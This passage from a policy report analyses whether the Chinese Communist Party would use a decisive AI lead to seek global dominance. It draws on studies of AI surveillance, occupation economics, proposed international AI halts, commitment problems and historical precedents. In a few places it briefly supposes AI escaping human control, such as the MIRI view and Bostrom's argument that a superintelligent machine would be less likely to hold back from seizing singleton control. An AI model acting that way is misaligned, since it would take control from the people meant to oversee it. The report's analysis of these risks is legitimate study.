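*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on what the technology does by itself. It combines data on nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies, with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats. Police bought more facial recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest.

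To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, because some conditions make protests more likely, especially when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. They found that the same weather led to less unrest in places whose police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely places differ) in the police's stock of AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by about half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks had no clear effect, which suggests that the result was not just a sign of better local government.

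Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people who keep order. But Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in each place was not random, and in two of their four main estimates the result passed only a loose test of statistical significance. Still, the systems they studied were much weaker than today's.

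### Why a foreign population would be harder

Chinese police began with identity records for almost everyone, officers who spoke the language, and decades of practice, all of which an invader would lack. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could recognise at least 30 million people. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes how the Party moved from open violence towards selective, early intervention, while leaving room for private business, foreign study and some public debate. Many Chinese people therefore had something to lose by protesting, and a conquered population might have less.

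Foreigners might also resist with weapons or sabotage. Few people in Xinjiang own guns, whereas Americans own about 400 million. Even without an army behind them, Hong Kong's protesters sawed down lampposts in 2019 that they suspected contained surveillance equipment. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* reports that Israel has used facial recognition in Gaza at checkpoints and on drone footage, so the technology can identify people in a hostile territory. But Israel still needed a large army there, and the war lasted two years.

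Relative population also matters. When riots broke out in Urumqi in 2009, Beijing flew in nearly 30,000 police and paramilitaries from 31 cities. People elsewhere in China outnumber Xinjiang's residents by almost 60 to one, but people abroad outnumber China's population by about five to one, so the Party would have no similar reserve if many countries rebelled at once.

Even in Xinjiang, the Party seems unsure of its local recruits. A visitor in 2018 saw Uyghur officers patrolling without firearms. Zenz found that assistant police in mostly Uyghur areas earned about as much as those elsewhere in the region, although ordinary incomes in the Uyghur areas were much lower. Machines could replace these recruits, but that would eliminate well-paid jobs that give some Uyghurs a reason to cooperate.

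### Whether conquest still pays

An occupier could afford a large garrison if the occupied country produced more than it cost to control. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay*, studied cases such as the German occupations of Western Europe and Japan's empire, and concluded that ruthless invaders can suppress resistance and profit from industrial societies. Many scholars had thought that nationalism made this impossible in modern societies, because workers would strike, sabotage machines or work slowly.

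Occupied France is the kind of case that best supports his argument. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) reports that France's payments to Germany rose from 19.5 percent of French output in 1940 to 55.5 percent in 1943. Germany demanded the money, and the collaborating government in Vichy decided how to raise it. French officials collected the taxes, sold the bonds and controlled prices, which spared the Germans much of the work. But the French economy shrank, and Occhino and colleagues calculate that the payments were equivalent to cutting French consumption by 16 percent for twenty years. An occupier could not have kept taking money at that rate for generations.

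Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, thinks Liberman's cases make conquest look more profitable than it is. The countries Germany occupied may have been those least willing to fight, and Britain might have been much harder to exploit than France. Liberman's only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, also seems to count against the view that conquest is profitable. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked to learn that subsidies to Eastern European allies cost $17 billion a year.

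Brooks also argues that advanced economies have become less rewarding to conquer. Skilled people can flee, investors avoid places where a conqueror may seize their money, and a supervisor can't easily tell whether an engineer is really working. Factories also depend on parts from many countries. Taiwan's chip plants are a current example, since they need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. An invader who captured them intact might still be unable to run them for long.

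This last objection weakens as the Party conquers more countries. If it controlled the Netherlands, Japan and the United States as well as Taiwan, it would control the whole supply chain, but it would still have to keep the engineers working and persuade someone to invest.

AI could reduce those problems by replacing the engineers. If laboratories and factories were automated, strikes would not stop production, and the Party would not need foreign workers or their consent. But the same machines could make almost everything in China, so the Party would have little reason to take foreign factories. Foreign land would still offer minerals, energy and places to build, but the Party could buy those, or seize a few mines and ports without governing the cities around them.

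So automation makes foreign societies easier to exploit and less worth exploiting. The argument from regime security can still hold, because the Party's motive there would be safety. Liberman left the benefit of neutralising hostile neighbours out of his calculations. But without a profit, the added safety alone would have to justify the whole expense of ruling foreigners. A conqueror that needed nothing from the people it ruled would also lose nothing by neglecting or killing them, unless they could still hurt it. Mass violence would then be one way to avoid the expense of governing, though it would give every surviving opponent a reason to fight to the end.

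### Ruling compared with supervising

The Party could avoid most of the work of an occupation by ruling through existing governments, as Germany did with Vichy France. Foreign governments could keep their own police, courts and tax offices, while the Party threatened the leaders at the top. The United States already has about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people, and the Party would not need to replace any of them if the US government obeyed it on weapons and AI.

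80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes how a dominant state could monitor rivals' technology for signs of danger and use cyberattacks or physical force against anyone who began to build power. AI would suit this monitoring because it could compare satellite images, electricity use, equipment purchases and intercepted messages from thousands of sites.

Inspection needs few people. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries with about 2,500 staff, some of whom do other work. Most of those countries accept its inspectors willingly, though, and it cannot punish the ones that don't. A worldwide veto would be harder to enforce, but even if it took 100 times as many people, the total would be 250,000. That is an eighth of China's active forces and less than 0.2 percent of the number that direct rule would need at Quinlivan's highest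 ratio.

Governments under inspection would still try to cheat. In the 1920s, while Allied inspectors were supervising Germany's disarmament, the German army secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union. If the Party supervised every country, no friendly government could shelter cheats, but AI may be easier to hide than an air force. Large data centres are conspicuous because they use so much electricity. But if better methods let people build dangerous systems with much less computing power, inspectors might have to search universities, offices and eventually homes. Supervision would then start to require police and informers, as an occupation does.

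Elections create another difficulty. Germany could deal with one French government for four years, but American voters could replace a president who gave in to Beijing with one who promised to defy it. The Party would have to repeat its threats after every election or start deciding who could run. Deciding who could run would move it from the third step of the scale, a veto over weapons and AI, towards the fifth, direct rule.

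| Step | Work that never ends | What AI would change | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Veto over weapons and AI | Inspecting sites and punishing cheats | Machines could watch thousands of sites at once | Finding small AI projects and keeping threats believable |
| 4. Dictating policies that affect the Party's security | Checking speech, sanctions and the treatment of exiles | Machines could read almost everything published | Making foreign police and courts act |
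| 5. Direct rule | Policing, taxing and administering whole populations | Machines could replace most clerks and many patrols | Resistance, local knowledge and the sheer number of people |

At the fourth step, the Party could find a critical article in any language within seconds, but it would still depend on foreign officials to silence the writer. Some officials would welcome tools to watch their own opponents. Beraja and colleagues counted 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies, so a compliant government could police its citizens with Chinese software and its own officers. A government that disliked its orders could stall by losing files, delaying hearings and blaming its judges. AI might expose the stalling, but the Party would still have to threaten the whole country to enforce an order about one article.

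Direct rule involves the most work that AI could take over, but it could still be the worst option. In the report's earlier invented example, the Party values staying in power at 100 units and faces a 10 percent risk of losing it to threats from abroad. Suppose defeating its rivals costs 2 units. A veto then reduces the risk to 3 percent and costs 1 unit to enforce, for a net gain of 4 units. Direct rule reduces the risk to 2 percent but costs 10 units, for a net loss of 4. AI would have to cut the cost of governing by more than 80 percent for direct rule to become the better choice, or by more than 85 percent if it also halved the cost of enforcing the veto.

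## Whether measures short of global control would be enough

A worldwide veto over weapons and AI would take far fewer people than direct rule, but it would still be a huge undertaking for a Party that wanted only to stay in power. With a decisive lead, the Party could also protect itself in more modest ways. The fifth premise is that nothing less demanding than dominance would protect the Party as well. That premise is false if these more modest measures, alone or together, would leave the Party about as safe.

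### Three limited options

The Party would probably start by using AI to strengthen its defences at home. Its AI systems could design chips, repair software flaws before foreign hackers found them, direct missile defences and read everything that crossed the border. The same systems would help against coups and protests, which control of other countries would do little to prevent, so the Party would want them whether or not it sought global control. The case for expansion depends on how much danger would remain once these defences were in place.

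A settlement in Asia would deal with the most likely war. The United States could renounce the defence of Taiwan and withdraw its forces from Japan and South Korea in return for Beijing's promise not to attack either country. Taiwan might accept Chinese sovereignty and keep its own government, or just promise never to declare independence. The Party would then have most of what it wants militarily without going beyond regional dominance, the second step on the scale of control. But if Taiwan kept its elections, it would remain an example of a Chinese-speaking democracy.

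The Party could also promise to leave America's government, weapons and laboratories alone if Washington accepted Party rule as permanent, stopped funding the Party's opponents and lifted the chip controls. The two countries exchanged vaguer pledges in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, which endorsed respect for sovereignty and non-interference in other states' internal affairs. Yet four decades later, Document No. 9 still accused Western embassies of cultivating the Party's enemies.

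| Option | Ideas | Economic pressure | Military force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences and censorship at home | Keeps most foreign criticism out of China, but does not silence it abroad | Ends dependence on foreign chips and most foreign oil, but ships still pass other countries' coasts | Stops today's weapons if the defences work, but perhaps not future ones |
| Settlement over Taiwan and US forces | Changes little unless Taiwan stops being a democracy | Makes a blockade or wartime sanctions less likely | Removes the likeliest cause of war, but not American submarines and long-range missiles |
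| Recognition in return for restraint | Ends government broadcasts and funding, but not private criticism | Lifts sanctions and chip controls until a later president restores them | Makes an attack less likely, but leaves American forces intact |

Together, the three options would remove much of the present economic and military danger. They would do less about ideas, the threat that the Party's documents treat as the gravest. But the third step, a veto over weapons and AI, has the same weakness, so it would add little protection against that threat.

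Confronting other great powers could also be wasteful. Delaney notes that the struggle would divert resources from very rapid economic growth and sacrifice trade with the loser.

### Why the Party might have to stop rivals from catching up

All three options work best while the Party stays ahead, and so far nobody has stayed far ahead in AI for long. The gap between American and Chinese models has averaged seven months. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Leaders may also misjudge their position. Axios reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, until Kimi K3 suggested in July that much of it might have gone. A decisive lead would have to be much larger than any of these gaps, but the Party could not assume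 that it would last.

In the invented figures used earlier, limited measures cut the foreign danger from 10 percent to 3 percent and gave the Party a net gain of 6 units, compared with 5 from dominance. Suppose there is a chance *c* that rivals catch up and the danger returns to 10 percent, in which case the Party would lose 7 units. The expected gain from limited measures is then 6 − 7*c*, so dominance is the better choice if *c* is above one in seven, or about 14 percent. If *c* is instead the chance that rivals overtake China and raise the danger to 30 percent, the expected gain is 6 − 27*c*, and dominance is the better choice if *c* is above about 4 percent.

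A Party that wanted lasting safety would therefore have a reason to stop other countries from building equally capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), describes what stopping AI development everywhere would involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to escape human control, and they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. A Party protecting its lead would have a different purpose but face much the same practical task.

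Under the plan, nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in January 2025. Any training run above a hundredth of that limit would need official approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by tracing sales, watching electricity use, listening to whistleblowers and demanding inspections at short notice.

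The plan also restricts research, because better methods would soon make the limits on chips useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 16 chips would need to look for clusters of about five a year later, and by the third year a single chip would be over the limit. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable and interview the people able to do it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, then sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their projects.

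Stopping the United States alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two leading countries halted their AI work without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If the Party enforced a halt worldwide, it would decide which chips other countries could own, which buildings its inspectors could enter and what foreign scientists could study. It would then have reached the third step on the scale, and perhaps part of the fourth, even if it had no wish to rule foreigners.

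Enforcing the rules would also be harder for the Party alone than for a joint regime. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to take part. Acting alone, the Party would have to impose the rules on a nuclear-armed United States, and to do that it would need a lead that defeats nuclear deterrence.

### Aschenbrenner's nonproliferation regime

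Leopold Aschenbrenner reached the same conclusion from the American side. In Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series, he warns that superintelligence could lead to cheap new weapons of mass destruction, and that a close race would leave no time to make AI safe. He does not trust a treaty between equals to prevent this. He argues that nuclear arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained little. With AI, cheating to gain a lead of even a few months might be decisive. He therefore wants an alliance of democracies to win the race and then "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world".

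He sets out the terms in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including dictatorships, and promise not to use it against them offensively. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, accept safety rules and limit technologies with military uses. He compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States would enforce the regime "if necessary", above all against Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups.

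Aschenbrenner would probably reject a comparison with Beijing. He thinks a dictator with superintelligence could end all dissent permanently, whereas he trusts American courts, elections and soldiers to restrain their own government. But whether Washington or Beijing held a worldwide veto over superintelligence, other countries would lose the right to develop it. His proposal is not American policy, and it does not establish what the Party would do. Still, he argues for such a veto mainly as a way to survive, which is the reasoning the fifth premise attributes to the Party.

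### Whether catching up would be so dangerous

If rivals only caught up, the Party's position would be roughly as strong as it is today, or stronger. It has ruled China since 1949 while facing an American military that was much stronger for most of that time. To justify global control, it would have to fear that rivals would overtake it, or that two equal powers with advanced AI would be far less safe than two nuclear powers are now.

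Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen make a related point about the United States in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in January 2026. Starting from defensive realism, they argue that a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security, and that China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat". In their view, America can safely show restraint because it has a very favourable position and a nuclear deterrent. They recommend that Washington invest in computing power, energy and supply chains at home, rely less on trade restrictions, replace some soldiers with machines, and avoid distant military commitments.

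A Party that accepted this reasoning would tolerate foreign laboratories as long as they did not endanger China. But the argument is weaker for China, which shares land borders with 14 countries, four of them nuclear-armed, and has American forces stationed nearby. Lonergan and Jensen are also concerned with a country's safety, while the Party wants to protect its own rule, which foreign ideas might threaten even if China were safe from attack. And they expect several centres of power in the coming decades, so they do not say what a state should do if it could prevent other centres from emerging.

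Good defences might make it harmless for rivals to catch up. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because AI may help to create weapons that are much easier to use than to stop, such as engineered diseases. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while, which is a serious problem if everyone gets the new technology at once. A Party with a decisive lead would be better placed because it could use its head start to prepare vaccines, secure software and shelters, but it still could not be sure of stopping a weapon that nobody had invented yet.

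The great powers could instead preserve a balance on purpose, advancing slowly together while the threat of sabotage discouraged either from breaking away. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal for such an arrangement, in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Delaney thinks a balance could last if each side could check that the other was complying, but that otherwise both would be tempted to cheat first.

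This might suit the Party well at present, because it is behind and a balance would protect it from an American lead as much as it protected America from a Chinese one. If the Party already had a decisive lead, a deal would mean giving up its superiority, and it might agree only if it feared losing control of its own AI. The best time for a deal is therefore before anyone is far ahead. A deal would also be harder to verify after years of chip production by countries that distrust each other, according to AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Smaller countries might see little difference, though. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, Brazil would still have to accept limits on its AI, but from two governments instead of one.

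A veto over one technology is also much less than control over how people live. Germany, Japan and Brazil have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and they still elect their own governments and write their own laws. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI systems and developing narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars. A similar veto held by Beijing might barely affect the daily lives of most Americans.

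However, advanced AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons and might soon do much of the work in hospitals, factories and armies. A country barred from the best systems would steadily weaken relative to China and find it harder to refuse further demands. The fifth premise is therefore much more plausible for a veto over AI than for control of other countries' laws and governments.

### Why Beijing's promises would be hard to believe

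The limited options also depend on trust. If Americans thought the Party would eventually use its lead against them, they would keep trying to catch up in secret, whatever agreements they had signed. That would give the Party more reason to inspect and control them.

Patell and Guest examine the same difficulty for the United States in *Demonstrating Restraint*. In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a rival has to decide whether to attack first. If the roles are reversed, Beijing is about to gain the advantage and Washington has to decide. A public promise binds Beijing only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. The power shift problem is that penalties that look severe today, such as sanctions or a ruined reputation, may be trivial beside what a country could gain once AI had made it far richer and stronger than everyone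 else.

Fear of being overtaken makes the promise even weaker. In one version of the model, the leading state suffers a loss if it holds back and rivals catch up. The penalty then has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance plus that loss. If the gain is 8 units and the loss is 7, the penalty has to be at least 15 instead of 8. Patell and Guest apply this version to an aggressive state, and assume that a restrained one gains nothing from dominance. A security-seeking Party fits neither description exactly, because it has no taste for conquest but might gain safety from dominance. If it did, then in the model it would act like the aggressive state.

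Patell and Guest discuss several ways to make a promise more believable, most of which would be harder for Beijing than for Washington. One is to make the pledge publicly, so that citizens and foreigners punish the government for breaking it. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy. The Party has no voters to fear and controls the press, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country with a decisive AI lead.

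The Party's pledge to Britain over Hong Kong is a discouraging precedent for promises that must survive a large shift in power and a change of leaders. In 1984 China promised that the city would keep its freedoms and legal system for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 1997 China's economy was smaller than Britain's. By 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, China's economy was about five times the size of Britain's, and the leaders who made the promise had given way to Xi. Britain says China has broken the agreement, which Beijing denies.

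Beijing could try to show that it is peaceful by making a one-time sacrifice, such as scrapping missiles, or a continuing one, such as paying for international inspectors every year. Patell and Guest find that neither works on its own, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. It would willingly make the same sacrifice and wait.

Beijing would be more convincing if it put up a deposit that it would lose by breaking its promise. For example, China could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, with the host country ready to seize or destroy them. Chinese laboratories already rent computing power overseas, which makes the idea more plausible. But a Party with a decisive lead would probably have most of its chips at home, and might be able to replace the rest easily. It could also try to recover the chips abroad by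 force, though it would then have to attack the host at the same time as its main victim.

Institutions can bind a government too. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and promoting officials with a record of restraint. China has no comparable check on its leader. In 2018 the National People's Congress voted by 2,958 to 2 to abolish the president's term limits, and since 2023 Xi has removed several of the country's most senior generals. Regular diplomacy is easier for Beijing to offer. It would not bind the Party, but frequent meetings would at least give foreigners some warning if the Party's aims were changing.

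The most ambitious proposals would build restraint into the technology.

- **AI that refuses to help.** Developers would train AI systems not to take part in attacks on other countries. China already requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so its regulators could add such a rule, but they could also remove it. Americans would need to know that no secret systems existed and that each system would refuse to help build a successor without the rule. That would mean foreign inspectors inside Chinese data centres, which the Party would be likely to resist.
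- **Weapons limited to defence.** These would fire only after an enemy attack, or switch themselves off when they crossed a border. The border rule is simpler to build and harder to fool. However, the Party regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would hardly accept a border in the Taiwan Strait. The limits would also have to cover most of China's arsenal, or it could attack with the rest.
- **Automatic penalties.** If sensors detected a Chinese first strike, a switch might cut the power to China's military data centres. The Party would have to trust that no foreign hacker could set it off with a false alarm, and rulers who fear overthrow are unlikely to take that risk.

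Even a sincere promise of restraint might not outlast the people who made it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem and give a formula for it. If *p* is the chance that a restrained state later becomes aggressive, its rival should refrain from attacking only when *p* is no greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being subjugated. If those harms are 30 and 100 units for the United States, it can tolerate a 30 percent chance. If each change of Chinese leader carries a 15 percent chance of a turn to aggression, the cumulative chance is about 28 percent after two changes and 39 percent, which is above the limit, after three. If sabotage could stop the Chinese project with only 5 units of harm to the United States, the limit would fall to 5 percent.

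Leaders who stay in office may also change once they have overwhelming power. Aschenbrenner, who trusts American institutions more than most, writes that anyone would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to use it. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise made before a government gains a decisive lead that would bind it afterwards, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work.

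Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, who will get one, or whether the winner would use it to destroy them. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. They add that a promise may not need to last forever, because rivals may expect to catch up eventually. But if the Party wanted lasting safety, the prospect of Washington catching up would give it a reason to break the promise.

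## What states with an overwhelming lead have done

No state has ever been strong enough to overrule all the others, so there is no exact precedent for a decisive AI advantage. But several states have had a huge lead over an opponent they feared. The third premise is that frightened states hold back only because they expect to lose too much by attacking. If that is right, these states should have attacked when an attack looked easy and held off when it looked hard. The table briefly answers the same four questions about four cases.

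| State | Size of its lead | Threat its leaders saw | Expected cost of acting | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–49 | The only atomic bombs, but few of them | Soviet armies and a future Soviet bomb | A long war and the probable loss of Western Europe | Proposed international control, then built alliances |
| United States after 1991 | Nearly half of the world's military spending by 2003 | Hostile smaller states and terrorists | Low in Iraq, very high in North Korea | Invaded Iraq, left North Korea alone |
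| Soviet Union in eastern Europe | A far larger army than any neighbour's | Revolt and reform spreading between communist states | Low in 1956 and 1968, higher in 1981 | Invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but not Poland |
| Qing empire, 1750s | Several hundred times the Dzungars' population | A steppe power that could win over Mongols and Tibetans | Too high until armies could get food across the steppe | Destroyed the Dzungar state and annexed its land |

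### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on a chapter by Nick Bostrom, treats those years as a missed chance for the United States to become an unchallengeable world government. One reader of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online guide to the same chapter, thought that a few bombs, quickly followed by more, could have given America control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

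The size of the arsenal supports the second reader's view. The table compares the Department of Energy's figures with the higher ones in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of American historical statistics.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The United States had very few bombs in the years when the Soviet Union was furthest from having one. In April 1947 it probably had parts for only seven, none of them fully assembled. The size of the arsenal was secret, and the government didn't release official figures for these years until 1993, as Norris notes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Most of the people who called for using the bombs therefore did not know how few there were.

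In May 1949, Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon and five other officers assessed the current US war plan, which was to bomb 70 Soviet cities in about a month. They concluded in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that even if every bomb reached its target, the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people but cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 percent, and not permanently. It would not by itself bring about a surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the people, most of whom would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, though it would later run short of fuel. The officers still recommended using atomic bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

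So the United States had a monopoly but not a decisive advantage. Its restraint in those years is weak evidence about what a state would do if it could win without a long war.

Some people wanted to act anyway. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and later campaigner against nuclear weapons, at times favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build a bomb. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory, was a prominent advocate of preventive war. Both men feared what the Soviet Union would do once it was stronger, and neither wanted Russian land. The argument from regime security expects the Party to think the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) cites Russell's proposal as a sign of what leaders might consider if a rival came close to an AI monopoly.

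President Truman first tried to negotiate. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would hand over its bombs once the controls were working. Moscow refused, partly because America's friends had most of the votes. The Baruch Plan resembles the third step on the scale of control, a worldwide veto over weapons, except that an international body would have held the veto. Truman wanted that veto for safety, but he did not go to war for it when Stalin refused. Waiting was easier because American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb in about 1953, four years later than it actually came.

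A better test came in the early 1960s, when the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and China had none. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme, which a few air raids might have set back by years. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. Some officials had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power, while an attack might bring retaliation in Asia and anger America's allies. China tested its first bomb a month later. Despite its enormous lead, the United States had let the Chinese Communist Party acquire a weapon that an attack might have delayed.

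### The United States after the Cold War

The Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States without a serious military rival. A draft of the Pentagon's planning guidance, leaked to the press in 1992, made preventing the rise of a new rival the first aim of American strategy, but officials softened the text after an outcry. The United States went on to bring former Soviet allies into NATO at their request, bomb Serbia in 1999 and overthrow the Taliban in 2001. It also helped China, its most likely future rival, to grow. Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. This is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's theory, which expects a dominant state to hold back potential challengers.

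The size of the threat alone does not explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea. In January 2002 President George W. Bush named both countries, with Iran, as an "axis of evil" seeking weapons of mass destruction. North Korea was closer to a nuclear bomb. It expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterwards, while inspectors in Iraq were finding no weapons of mass destruction.

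The Bush administration invaded Iraq in 2003 but negotiated with North Korea. North Korea had thousands of guns within range of Seoul, a city of about 10 million people, and a war there could have killed hundreds of thousands. Iraq's army had collapsed within days in 1991 and was weaker by 2003. The White House budget director expected a war in Iraq to cost $50 billion to $60 billion.

This comparison strongly supports the idea that cost holds a frightened state back. It also shows that leaders can badly misjudge both the danger and the cost. The Iraqi weapons did not exist, and the United States eventually spent more than $800 billion. A government that believes it can remove a danger cheaply may act even if it is wrong.

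### The Soviet Union and its allies

The Soviet interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia are the nearest precedent for the Party, because in both cases a ruling communist party acted out of fear for its system. On 30 October 1956, with Hungarians in revolt against their communist government, the Soviet leadership decided to negotiate and withdraw its troops. It reversed itself the next day, when Nikita Khrushchev told his colleagues that leaving would look weak and encourage the West. The invasion killed about 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers.

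Czechoslovakia did not revolt. Its communist leader, Alexander Dubček, promised in 1968 to stay in the Soviet alliance, but he also ended censorship and allowed open political debate. The party leader in neighboring Soviet Ukraine warned that the reforms were unsettling people there. In August, about a quarter of a million troops from the Soviet Union and its allies occupied Czechoslovakia, whose army stayed in its barracks. The threat was much like the one in Document No. 9. Moscow soon replaced Dubček with a more obedient leader, so its response came close to the fifth step on the scale.

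But the Soviet leaders did not always send troops. In December 1981, they privately agreed not to send them to Poland even if Solidarity, an independent trade union with some 10 million members, came to power. Soviet troops were already fighting in Afghanistan, and the leaders feared Western sanctions. Poland's own government suppressed the union a few days later.

Finland is hard to reconcile with the view that a frightened dictatorship must eliminate free neighbours. It had elections, private business and a border less than 200 kilometres from Leningrad. Moscow could have tried to make it communist, but settled for a treaty in 1948 that kept Finland out of any alliance against the Soviet Union. In return, the Finns were careful not to offend Moscow. A Finnish publisher declined to bring out Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, and the Finnish translation first appeared in Sweden.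 The Finns had fought the Soviet army hard in two wars, and they stayed free partly because conquering them would have meant another hard fight. But Moscow made no serious attempt to end Finnish democracy over the next 40 years, though for most of that time it had a huge nuclear arsenal and Finland had no ally. It feared reform among communists, which its own citizens might copy, more than it feared a small capitalist country.

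### The end of the Dzungar state

China's last dynasty, the Qing, came from Manchuria and ruled from 1644 to 1912. For decades its main rival in Inner Asia was the state of the Dzungars, western Mongols who lived in what is now northern Xinjiang and eastern Kazakhstan. The Dzungars probably numbered about 600,000, against some 200 million Qing subjects, but Qing emperors had good reason to fear them. In 1690 a Dzungar army came within a few hundred kilometres of Beijing, and in 1717 another took Lhasa. Because many Mongols followed Tibetan Buddhism, a Dzungar ruler who controlled the Dalai Lama could have turned the dynasty's Mongol allies against it.

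The Qing could not use their greater numbers against the Dzungars because they could not feed an army so far from home. In *China Marches West* (2005), the historian Peter Perdue writes that Qing troops could stay in the steppe for only about three months. A Qing army that advanced too far in 1731 lost most of its men, and the two sides later agreed a truce. By the 1750s, officials could buy grain in the growing markets of northwestern China and store it in depots along the route. Meanwhile, the Dzungars were fighting one another over the succession, and one of their leaders, Amursana, had defected to the Qing.

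The Qianlong emperor attacked in 1755 against the advice of most of his ministers, and his troops took the Dzungar heartland almost without a fight. He planned to divide the Dzungars under four rulers, each too weak to threaten him, rather than govern the territory directly. Amursana, who wanted to rule all the Dzungars, rebelled within months. The emperor then ordered his generals to destroy the Dzungars as a people. The nineteenth-century Chinese historian Wei Yuan estimated that 40 percent died of smallpox, the army killed 30 percent and 20 percent fled. By 1759, the Qing had annexed the territory and the oasis towns to its south.

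This case fits the argument from regime security better than any other. The same dynasty held much the same fear for more than 60 years, and it removed the threat soon after it had the means. The failure of the four-ruler plan also gives reason to doubt that a dominant state would stop at supervision. But Qianlong wanted glory as well as safety, and in old age he boasted of his campaigns. The Qing also did not keep expanding, since they accepted tribute from the Kazakhs further west and made no serious attempt to conquer them.

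When leaders feared a particular opponent and expected an easy campaign, they usually attacked, as in 1755, 1956, 1968 and 2003. When they feared an opponent who could hurt them badly, they usually waited. The clearest exception is the American decision not to attack China in 1964, although the political consequences of an attack still had some influence. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and people remember invasions better than decisions not to invade, so the true share of frightened states that held back is probably higher. None of the four attacks was meant to remove every possible future threat. A Party that behaved like the Qing or the Soviet leadership would use a decisive AI lead first against whoever frightened it most. It would reach global control only if it feared the United States most, or if fear led it to move against one rival after another.

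### Why leaders might leave a decisive advantage unused

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed reasons why a group of people with a decisive advantage might not use it to create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker that no one can challenge. He did so to argue that a superintelligent machine would be less likely to hold back. A Party with a decisive AI advantage would fall somewhere between the human group and the machine, since people would make the decision and machines would do most of the work of carrying it out.

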